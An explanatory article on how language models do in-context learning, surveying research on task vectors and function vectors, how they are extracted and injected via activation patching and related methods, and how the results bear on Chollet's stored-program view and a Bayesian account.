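# Function vectors, task vectors and the stored-program reading of language models

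## In-context learning and how researchers intervene on a model's internal states

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Two research groups independently found that a model running on such a prompt forms an internal vector, a long list of numbers, that represents the task. When researchers insert this vector into the model's internal state as it processes a prompt with no examples, the model will often do the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) called it a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built theirs in a different way and called it a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

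Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a competent language model continues with "light". Each worked pair is a demonstration, and "dark" is the query, the new input the model must answer. Removing the demonstrations leaves the zero-shot prompt "dark →", which contains no hint of opposites, so the continuation could just as well be a French translation or "chocolate".

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested in-context learning at scale with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, typically putting 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt. Until then, good performance on a new task had usually required fine-tuning, which means training the model further on thousands of examples and changing its weights to produce the right outputs. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned for these tests, so it is puzzling that the same fixed weights can turn "dark"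 into "light" when the demonstrations are pairs of opposites, and "Japan" into "Tokyo" when they are countries and capitals. The model was trained only to predict the next piece of text, and was not set either task during training.

The model may simply be recognising a familiar pattern, since its training text is full of opposites and capitals. Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. The question also matters outside engineering. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that researchers long counted learning from a few examples as an important part of human intelligence, and took the failures of older systems as a sign that people build models of the world while machines only match patterns. Language models are good at learning from a few examples,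 but one can still describe what they do as completing a pattern.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three models of three to four billion weights a dozen example lines with invented labels, "bar" for complaints about a meal or a place and "foo" for pleasant evenings. Given a new complaint, the models output "bar". Pretraining cannot have supplied that pairing, so a model has to get it from the prompt, in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). It could already have learned to tell praise from complaint during pretraining, though.

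### From the prompt to the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use this design, called the transformer.

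At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. For the last token of a prompt, Todd and colleagues write the update like this:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, hₗ₋₁ is the stream one layer earlier, aₗⱼ is the output of attention head j in layer l, and mₗ is the output of that layer's feed-forward network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Function vectors depend on the fact that everything enters the stream by addition, which lets a researcher take out a single head's contribution, average it over many prompts, or add it somewhere else.

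An attention head moves information between positions. For the current token, it assigns weights that sum to one, only to that token and earlier ones. It then takes a weighted average of vectors computed at those positions and adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's residual stream. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so it can transform the information already there but cannot bring in information from other positions. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further calculation turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, "light" should get the highest probability.

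The heads are therefore the only route by which "hot → cold" can affect what happens at the final arrow. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, express the effect on a single head as an exact identity:

u = w u′ + b

With the demonstrations present, the head's output is u = wu′ + b. Here u′ is what the head would output if it could draw only on the other tokens, "dark →", w is the share of attention that stays on those tokens, and b is what the head brings in from the demonstrations. If a head puts 70% of its attention on the demonstrations, w is 0.3, so the contribution of "dark →" is scaled down to 0.3u′ and b supplies the rest. This follows from algebra and holds for any prompt, but it doesn't show whether b contains something like "give the opposite" or only a set of likely answers.

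A model's weights are the same whether the demonstrations show opposites or capitals, so the difference between the two tasks must lie in the activations, the vectors that the network computes as it processes the prompt. Researchers have to examine these activations to find out whether a single one holds the task or the information is scattered across many positions and combined only at the end to produce an answer.

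### Reading an activation and changing it

The simplest way to inspect a model's internal states is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Normally the unembedding runs only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer, turning the vector there into a ranked list of words. In a *PatchLens* example with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" gives "France" first and "Paris" third. The blog post applied the lens to GPT-2, whose largest version passes vectors of 1,600 numbers through 48 layers. Early layers often gave nonsense or a wrong word of the right type, and the guesses improved with depth. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at a middle layer, though the text continued with "billion".

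The lens can miss information that the model holds. In the same post's test of a text that repeats a phrase ending in "plasma", the word appeared as the prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some trace of it before then, in a form that the lens could not turn into the word, so a vector that reads as gibberish may still carry a task. A high-ranking word can also mislead, because later layers may overwrite it, as Lincroft and colleagues point out. A vector that reads as "Paris, London, Madrid" therefore does not necessarily carry the function from countries to capitals.

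Finding information in an activation also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand, a network that takes three digits and outputs their sum. Its three internal units hold the sum of the first two digits, the sum of all three, and the third digit alone. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from an activation, would recover the partial sum 5 without error. However, the output step multiplies the partial sum by zero, so it would be wrong to conclude from the probe that the network adds the first two digits and then the third. Setting the partial-sum unit to 100 leaves the output at 9, whereas setting the full-sum unit to 100 changes the output to 100.

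Researchers intervene on activations because probes find only correlations, which can arise for many reasons. When a researcher sets an activation by hand and keeps the input the same, any change in the output must come from that intervention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

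The main intervention is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with one recorded in another. It takes three runs. The first, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", yields "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but swaps in one saved activation from the first. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. Patching the "Tower" state from the logit-lens example into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris", even though "Paris" ranked only third in the logit-lens reading of that state.

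Activation patching only detects processing that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show this with the same Colosseum sentence. Using a source prompt about the Louvre locates the part of the model that deals with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the part that deals with the choice of attribute.

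The direction of patching also matters. Patching an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from a failing run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if an output needs both of two components, restoring only one doesn't recover the output, but breaking either one destroys it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the output, and breaking one has no visible effect.

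Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of importing another. For instance, one could replace a single head's output with its average over many prompts and see whether the probability of "light" falls. A cruder method replaces the output with zeros, but zero is not a neutral value for an activation, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled. When Gao and Gao ablated about two dozen heads in their foo/bar experiments, the model's preference for the correct label nearly tripled. Those heads had been suppressing whichever label came last in the prompt, and without them the model leaned towards that label. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other heads sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these other heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

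All of these results depend on how the experimenter sets up the intervention. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the outcome can change with the replacement value, the measure of success and the set of prompts used for comparison. It also cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching part of an activation can change behaviour by switching on a dormant pathway that the model was not using for the task. An intervention shows that a vector can cause a behaviour, but further experiments are needed to establish whether it normally does.

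The central experiment on task and function vectors is injection, which means putting the vector into the residual stream of another prompt. To test antonyms, the researcher takes a vector from prompts like "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" and puts it into a zero-shot prompt such as "tall →", at the last token and a chosen layer. The researcher either overwrites the state there with the vector, which is ordinary patching, or adds the vector to it. If the model then outputs "short", the vector was sufficient to make it perform the task without demonstrations. The vector may still not be necessary, since the model could reach the same answer from the full prompt in other ways.

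### Task vectors in weights and in activations

The term "task vector" had another meaning first. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used it for a difference between two sets of weights. Fine-tune a model on a task, subtract the original weights from the new ones, and the result is the task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pre-trained

Adding a multiple of τ to a model's weights improves its performance on the task, and subtracting one reduces it. In one test the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in performance on ordinary text.

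Hendel and colleagues deliberately borrowed the term "task vector" from the weight-space work because they saw a shared motivation. Their task vector is the residual-stream state at the last token of a prompt with demonstrations, taken at a middle layer. It has one number for each dimension of the residual stream, whereas the weight-space vector has one for each weight in the model. It comes from a forward pass, without fine-tuning, and affects only the run into which researchers inject it. Terminology still varies. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, uses "function vector" for both Hendel's vectors and Todd's. The weight-space kind is not part of the argument about in-context learning, which concerns what a model does while its weights stay fixed.

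The same activation vectors serve as evidence for two accounts of how a language model performs a task. Todd and colleagues compare them to function references in programming, where a program can hold a pointer to one of its own functions and call it later on any input. On their account, the vector triggers a procedure that performs the task, rather than performing it itself. The AI researcher François Chollet, in the essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023), describes a language model as a database of millions of "vector programs" learned in training. Part of the prompt acts as a key that retrieves one of these programs or, since the database is continuous, something in between several. In both accounts, something compact calls up a procedure that the weights already make possible. They differ on whether that procedure is a function that the model represents separately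 from its inputs and applies by machinery common to many tasks, or a stored program, perhaps blended with its neighbours, that the prompt retrieves.

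## How task vectors and function vectors are extracted and tested

The evidence for both accounts comes from two experiments published in October 2023. Hendel and colleagues copied the model's entire state at one position and one layer. Todd and colleagues searched for the attention heads that supply information about the task and copied only their outputs. A success rate of 60% or 80% can mean different things depending on what the researchers copied, how they inserted it and which queries they counted.

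### Separating the rule from the query

Hendel and colleagues started from an idea in statistical learning theory. Many learning methods use examples to pick one rule from a family of rules, and then apply that rule to new inputs. With a linear classifier, for instance, the examples determine a list of coefficients and are no longer needed after that.

A transformer doesn't have to work like this. It receives the demonstrations and the query together, so it could compare the query with each demonstration and reuse the answer of the closest match. In that case there would be no rule anywhere in the model that existed apart from the query. The hypothesis was that there is one, and that the model's output can be split like this:

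T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

T is the whole model, S is the set of demonstrations and x is the query. A turns the demonstrations into a vector, θ, without using the query. f produces the answer from the query and θ, without using the demonstrations. In the version the researchers tested, the first L layers implement A, the remaining layers implement f, and θ is the residual stream after layer L at the final arrow.

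An ordinary run doesn't keep these two jobs apart. The final arrow comes after the query, so the early layers can mix the query into θ, and the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. The experiment closes off both routes. Take the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". The researchers replace "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", run the model and save the state at the last arrow after layer L. Whatever that vector contains, it has no information about corn. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the state at the arrow with the saved vector. From there on, the model has the word "Corn" and the vector, but no demonstrations. (They also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, which gave poor results.)

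The researchers chose L by testing different layers on a separate set of examples and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in models of different sizes. Presumably the arrow's representation does not yet encode the task at earlier layers, and after later layers, too few remain to apply it.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested 18 tasks on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks included finding the next letter of the alphabet, translating single words, forming plurals, giving antonyms and naming capitals, and every answer was a single token. With an injected vector, the models kept on average 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither the vector nor demonstrations, they reached only 10 to 20%.

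Results varied a good deal between tasks. LLaMA 13B, one of Meta's models, gave correct antonyms 19% of the time from the bare query, 74% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations. When the task was to give the next letter of the alphabet, accuracy was 100% with the vector and 94% with demonstrations. Picking the first item of a list is a much less useful test, because the three LLaMA models already did that 77 to 96% of the time when they were given only the list and an arrow.

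If the vector represents the task, it should not depend much on which demonstrations or dummy query produced it. To check this, the researchers made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, changing both each time. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, and each task formed its own cluster in a two-dimensional plot.

Because the second run had no demonstrations in its prompt, it left open whether the later layers would still use the vector when demonstrations were present. Hendel and colleagues tested this by injecting a vector from task B into a prompt with demonstrations of task A. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With next-letter demonstrations and a vector for capitalising, it capitalised 77% of the time. With demonstrations of picking the last item of a list and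 a vector for picking the first, it picked the first 78% of the time. Without injection, the model had followed the same demonstrations with 92 to 96% accuracy.

So the layers after L rely mainly on the vector, even when contrary demonstrations are available. This is stronger evidence than the basic injection result, but it comes from only three pairs of tasks, and in two of them the model failed to follow the vector about a fifth of the time. The list result is also hard to interpret because some of the models readily pick the first item anyway.

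### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues began with a similar observation in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They averaged its last-token state over many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 of a zero-shot prompt, the model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. This suggested that the state contains the task along with much other information. To isolate the task information, they looked in the attention heads, because information from the demonstrations can reach the last token only through them.

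In the antonym task, for example, each prompt lists ten word pairs in a question-and-answer format, such as "Q: hot A: cold", and ends with a new word and an empty answer. The researchers run the model on 100 such prompts, keeping only those it answers correctly, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. They average each head's output over the prompts. The words differ from prompt to prompt and should largely average out, while anything the prompts share, including the task, remains. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so this gives 448 average vectors.

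Most of those heads probably have little to do with the task. To find the ones that matter, the researchers shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that "hot" might come with "short" and "up" with "cold". The prompt still has the right format and the right sort of words, but no consistent relation between questions and answers. They run the model on the shuffled prompt and note the probability of the correct antonym. Then they run it again with a single head's output replaced by that head's average from the proper antonym prompts. The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect:

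CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = f(p̃ | aₗⱼ := āₗⱼ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, aₗⱼ is the output of head j in layer l, āₗⱼ is its average over the proper prompts, and f(…)[y] is the model's probability for the correct answer y. If patching one head raises the probability of "light" from 10% to 15%, that head's effect on the prompt is 0.05.

The average indirect effect is the mean of these values over all the shuffled prompts and all the tasks. For GPT-J, the researchers used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. Patching each of the 448 heads separately for every prompt takes about 200,000 runs of the model. The most influential head had an average effect of only about 0.05, so no single head restores the task.

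The last step in building the vector is to add the strongest heads together:

vₜ = Σ āₗⱼ, over the heads with the highest average indirect effect

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used the top ten heads, because adding more brought little improvement on most tasks. They chose these function-vector heads from the average over tasks and used the same ten for every task. The antonym vector and the capital-city vector therefore come from the same heads and differ only in what those heads output.

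To test the antonym vector, the researchers added it to a zero-shot prompt such as "Q: tall A:" about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J). The answer counted as correct if the most probable next token was "short". GPT-J answered 48.2% of antonym queries correctly, about twice the rate with the averaged state added instead.

The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

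| Model | Heads summed | Injection layer | Zero-shot prompt: without → with vector | Shuffled demonstrations: without → with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 10 | 9 of 28 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 50 | 15 of 44 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 100 | 26 of 80 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

These scores cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations. GPT-J's 57.5% is therefore the share of its own ten-demonstration successes that the vector reproduced, not its accuracy on the six tasks. When Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test on all queries, the results were nearly the same, with small drops on a few tasks. For answers longer than one token, they checked only the first token.

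Zero-shot prompts are the harder test, because shuffled demonstrations still include examples of what an answer looks like. GPT-J got 39.1% right on shuffled prompts without an added vector. Adding the averaged state instead of the function vector raised its accuracy to 79.5% on shuffled prompts, but only to 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. Evidently, a vector can correct a misleading prompt and still fail to set up the task when there are no demonstrations.

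The six tasks in the table were also somewhat easier than the rest. On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot score with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the largest Llama 2. Injecting the vector works best in the early and middle layers, and the effect drops sharply about two-thirds of the way through the network.

### Moving the vector into ordinary text

So far the test prompts have had the same question-and-answer format as the prompts that produced the vector. A vector that worked only in that format might represent something like "fill in the blank in this kind of list". Todd and colleagues therefore tried 20 other formats, such as "input: … output: …". GPT-J's average zero-shot score across these formats was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, though the score varied a lot between formats.

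They also tested the vectors in ordinary sentences, adding the vector at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated. They counted a success if the right antonym appeared within five tokens. When asked to complete a sentence about what "limitless" means, GPT-J normally wrote "without limits", but with the antonym vector it wrote "finite". In a sentence about looking up "marriage" in a dictionary, the vector changed the definition from a legal union to "divorce".

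With the vector added, the share of completions with the correct antonym rose from below 3% to between 46% and 68% across five sentence templates. One template contains the wording "can be understood as a synonym for", yet the model still gave an antonym 52.7% of the time, for example calling "injure" a synonym for "heal". This is a tougher test than supplying a task where the prompt contains none, because the vector has to override what the sentence calls for.

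Other tasks transferred as well. GPT-J continued a sentence about what to visit in Italy with Florence, but with Rome when given the capital-city vector. The results depended on the prompt's wording. The French translation vector succeeded 51% of the time after "The word "x", means" but only 19% after "When I think of x, I usually".

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a limit to this portability. When they extracted function vectors for the same concept from different input formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, the vectors were nearly orthogonal. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a vector extracted from one format can still work in many others. But it is evidence against the idea that a model has exactly one vector for "opposite" that every antonym prompt activates.

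### Overwriting a state and adding to one

The two methods require slightly different computations from the model. Overwriting the state at the arrow deletes whatever the model had computed there about the query, and may leave traces of the dummy query in its place. The later layers then have to retrieve "Corn" from its own position in the prompt. Adding a function vector preserves anything the model has already computed about the query.

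Two states at the same kind of token share a lot that has nothing to do with the task, and adding one whole state to the other roughly doubles this shared content. That may be partly why the averaged state did so badly on GPT-J's zero-shot prompts. Summing the outputs of a few selected heads leaves most of the shared content out.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, put both methods in the same form by defining the task vector as a difference:

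θ = h_demonstrations − h_zero-shot

θ is the difference between h_demonstrations and h_zero-shot, so adding it to h_zero-shot is the same as replacing h_zero-shot with h_demonstrations. In a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, with injection at the middle layer, the task vector scored an average of 37.8% across seven datasets and the function vector scored 37.3%.

That near-tie is more informative than the scores in the two original papers, which used different methods. Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer in each model and compared accuracy with the model's normal performance. Todd and colleagues fixed the layer at about a third of the depth and left out queries that the model got wrong when given demonstrations. The tasks and prompt formats also differed, so the higher retention figure for task vectors does not show that they are the better representation.

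The name "function vector" is also used for more than one construction. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), it means a direction obtained by subtracting one average activation from another. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts one from each prompt instead of averaging over a dataset. Results about one kind of function vector may therefore not hold for another.

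### Choosing the heads differently

Researchers soon adopted the patching procedure as a standard way to find function-vector heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, uses it to score heads on 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. The procedure requires a separate run for every head on every prompt. It can also miss heads that matter only in combination, because it tests them one at a time.

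In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) replaced the patching search with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method runs the model once, then works backwards from the correct answer to assign each component a share of the credit. Their prompts contained written instructions such as "Find the antonym" and no demonstrations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) had already extended function vectors to such prompts.

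For each instruction, Pham and colleagues marked by hand the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". A head scores highly if the backward pass assigns credit to its attention from the last token to those words. The researchers selected 20 heads in each of three models with 3 to 8 billion weights and tested the resulting vectors on zero-shot prompts.

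Relevance propagation was about 500 times faster than patching, processing some 1,300 prompts a minute on one graphics card where patching managed three. It also improved accuracy in every model, by up to 19.4 percentage points, but only when a single set of heads had to serve all the tasks. When the researchers chose heads separately for each task, patching did about as well. Patching's lower accuracy may therefore come mostly from averaging over tasks, which can exclude heads that only a few tasks need. In the smallest model, capitalisation and translation worked to a meaningful degree only with the heads found by relevance propagation.

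Pham and colleagues also put each head's average output back where it came from, instead of summing the outputs and adding the total at one layer. This removes the need to choose an injection layer, and it raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. Todd and colleagues had tried something similar on GPT-J, adding each output at its own layer, and found little difference overall, though it helped with past tenses and hurt French translation. The benefit seems to depend on the model or the type of prompt, both of which differed between the two studies.

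Some of the remaining failures come from the scoring. Pham and colleagues examined the 41 wrong answers that remained on the antonym task with the best combination of methods. In 17 cases the model had given a synonym of the expected word, such as "bad" instead of "evil" as the opposite of "goodness". In another nine it had produced what could be the start of a valid antonym, such as "non". Only 15 were real mistakes, such as answering "enormous" for "huge". Accuracy rises to 96% if the other 26 are not counted as errors. Exact-match scores can therefore make a vector look weaker than it is, at least on tasks with several acceptable answers.

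### Subtracting what a head normally does

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) estimated what each head would do if no task were present. They ran the model on a large body of ordinary text and recorded how much attention each head pays, on average, from one kind of token to another, and what it writes as a result. They call this average behaviour the head's mean field.

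The antonym prompts in this experiment end in a colon. For each head, the researchers take its average output at that colon over the task prompts, and subtract the output that the mean field predicts for a colon in general:

r = average output on task prompts − output expected from ordinary text

A head with a large r does something on these prompts that it doesn't usually do at a colon. The researchers select the ten heads with the largest r. This selection takes one run per prompt and needs no shuffled demonstrations. The researchers can then inject either the heads' average outputs, as in the original method, or the deviations r.

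The choice of heads and the choice of what to inject are independent, so Adler and colleagues tested all four combinations. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 40 unseen queries in each of three data splits.

| Task | Heads from patching, average output | Heads from patching, deviation | Heads from mean field, average output | Heads from mean field, deviation |
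|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country → capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country → language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country → currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English → French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The original method averages 38% over the six tasks and the full mean-field method 39%. The best average, 58%, comes from selecting heads by patching and then injecting their deviations from the expected output. For those heads, subtracting the expected output never lowered the score and sometimes raised it by 30 points or more. This may be because the raw averages contain a lot of routine activity that the model already has at a colon, and adding it again interferes with the task. But the subtraction didn't help with the heads selected by the mean-field method, and it made French translation noticeably worse.

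The two methods had only two or three of their ten heads in common for any task. The patching heads were in layers 12 to 15, while the mean-field heads were in layers 6 to 9. Both sets could still trigger antonyms and past tenses. Pham and colleagues likewise found that relevance propagation and patching selected mostly different heads. It is therefore risky to assume that a model contains exactly one function vector for each task. Any experiment on what a function vector contains examines the output of one particular extraction method.

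The methods sometimes agree. On GPT-J, mean-field selection recovered four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had used, and the two approaches performed equally well on the tasks Adler and colleagues considered. No method produced a working capital-city vector in the much smaller GPT-2. With the deviation vector, GPT-2 named a capital on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one.

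### Training the vector

Another possible improvement is to stop treating all the selected heads equally. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) gives each head a learned weight and builds a separate vector for each layer from the heads in that layer:

vₗ = Σⱼ ωₗⱼ āₗⱼ

The original function vector gives every selected head a weight of one and every other head a weight of zero. Learned weights let some heads contribute more than others, but the vector is still built from the heads' outputs when the model processes demonstrations.

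Yang and colleagues trained a vector instead of extracting one. They added it to the state of a zero-shot prompt and used gradient descent to adjust its values until the model gave the correct answers, keeping the model's own weights fixed. In the same Llama 3.1 8B test, the trained vector scored 83.5%, compared with about 37% for the extracted vectors and slightly under 80% for eight demonstrations in the prompt. The trained vector did better than both extracted ones at every layer and was much less sensitive to token position. When the researchers moved the injection from the last token to the fourth, it still scored 78.4%, while the extracted vectors fell below 3%.

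The extracted vectors' low score of 37% on these tasks is therefore partly due to how researchers obtain them, since a single vector can score higher. The trained vector is weaker evidence about in-context learning, though, because it is optimised on labelled answers and can include information that no set of demonstrations would lead the model to produce. It shows what one added vector can make a fixed model do. To find out what a model does when it reads "hot → cold, up → down", researchers still need vectors taken from runs on such prompts, even though those vectors score lower.

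## The stored-program reading: a prompt looks up a vector program

The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program* quotes a post of 3 October 2023 in which François Chollet described vector programs, which in his view models learn as a by-product of compressing language. He published the longer essay on 9 October, and the papers by Hendel and Todd appeared later that month. Because the essay came first, it can't be an interpretation of task vectors or function vectors, though someone who had read it might have expected something like them.

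### From word arithmetic to vector programs

The argument in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* starts from word2vec, a Google model of 2013 that gave each word one vector. Training moved the vectors of words that often occur together closer to each other. Nobody trained the model to do arithmetic with words, but it could:

V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) ≈ V(queen)

Subtracting "man" from "woman" leaves an offset that turns a male noun into its female counterpart, so adding it to "king" gives a point near "queen". Chollet mentions other offsets, including one for plurals and one that leads from a wild animal to the most similar pet. Each works like a small function that the model picked up while learning which words go together. (Researchers have since found offsets of this kind at work inside language models too.)

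Chollet argues that language models organise their internal space in a similar way. In his account, attention mixes the vectors of different tokens and gives more weight to those that are already close, so each layer builds a new space out of the previous one. He infers that the space is continuous, so that a small move changes the meaning only a little and a point between two others has an intermediate meaning. His argument makes continuity plausible but doesn't establish it, because an attention head compares learned transformations of the vectors, not the vectors themselves, and the feed-forward networks do more than average the vectors together.

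Language models differ from word2vec mainly in how complicated their functions can be. A word2vec offset moves every word by the same amount in the same direction. A language model passes its vectors through dozens of layers with non-linear steps, so it can learn a function that rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Chollet considers "program" a better word than "function" for something this complex.

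### The prompt as a search query

In Chollet's continuous database, a prompt that falls between two programs can retrieve a program that never occurred in the training text, whereas an ordinary database returns only what someone put in. Some of these in-between programs are useful generalisations, while others produce hallucinations.

Chollet's example is the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", followed by a poem. The words "rewrite" and "in the style of" form the program key, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs. The essay discusses only instructions, but the idea extends easily to demonstrations. In "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", the two pairs would together form the key, and "dark" the input.

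Chollet's evidence for retrieval is that models are sensitive to wording. A prompt that begins "Lyrically rephrase this text" should lead to a program close to the first one, with similar but not identical behaviour. There are thousands of variants, and no reason to expect that the first one a user tries will work best. He therefore compares prompt engineering to trying different keywords in a search engine. He argues that this search would be unnecessary if the model understood the request, because "rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same information about the task.

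Sensitivity to wording shows that models interpret instructions imperfectly, but not that they retrieve programs. A model with one general procedure for applying functions could also be sensitive to wording if some prompts led to a more accurate representation of the function than others. Chollet calls the database analogy only a mental model and recommends keeping several in mind.

### Where function vectors would fit

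The essay does not identify any part of the network as the key or the program, so readers have to infer how it connects to function vectors. Discussions of Chollet's view usually don't try to make this connection. For example, *LLMs as a Repository of Vector Programs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2024) restates the view without mentioning either paper, though it came out more than a year after both.

Chollet defines a vector program as a highly non-linear function from the model's internal space to itself. A function vector is a single point in that space, so it can't be a program in this sense. It fits better as the key used to look up a program. The early layers would turn the demonstrations into a key, and the later layers would use it to run the program on the query. Injection would then work because it supplies the key directly. Todd and colleagues' comparison with a function reference fits the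 result equally well, so a successful injection alone can't distinguish between the two readings.

The geometry of the vectors gives Chollet's reading mixed support. Hendel and colleagues found that vectors for the same task cluster together even when the demonstrations differ, as one would expect if similar prompts led to neighbouring places. But Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when the question format changed. This doesn't refute Chollet, because changing the format is a bigger change than replacing "rewrite" with "rephrase", but it does mean that one program would need several keys that lie far apart.

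### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A related mathematical account predates the stored-program reading by two years. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that documents are coherent. For example, a short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of text it is reading, which they call the latent concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers the same concept from the examples and answers "Polish".

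In this account, the prediction is an average over all concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The average weights the prediction under each concept by that concept's probability given the prompt. With more demonstrations, one concept gets almost all the weight, and the model has in effect selected a task.

The selection can be fast. Suppose that "give the opposite" starts with a probability of 1% and a rival task with 99%, and that each demonstration is ten times as likely under opposites. After one demonstration the odds are still about ten to one against opposites. After three they are 1,000 to 99 in favour, a probability of 91%, and a fourth raises it to 99%. In general, the n demonstrations multiply the weight of a rival concept θ, relative to the correct one θ*, by

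exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially.

Real prompts complicate this because they don't look like training documents. A prompt can go straight from "German" at the end of one demonstration to "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next, which a biography wouldn't do. Xie and colleagues proved that selection still works, in the limit of many demonstrations, if each one provides enough information about the concept to outweigh the error from these unnatural transitions. When the concepts are too similar to separate completely, the expected error still falls as each demonstration gets longer. The inputs themselves therefore help to identify the task, in addition to their pairing with outputs.

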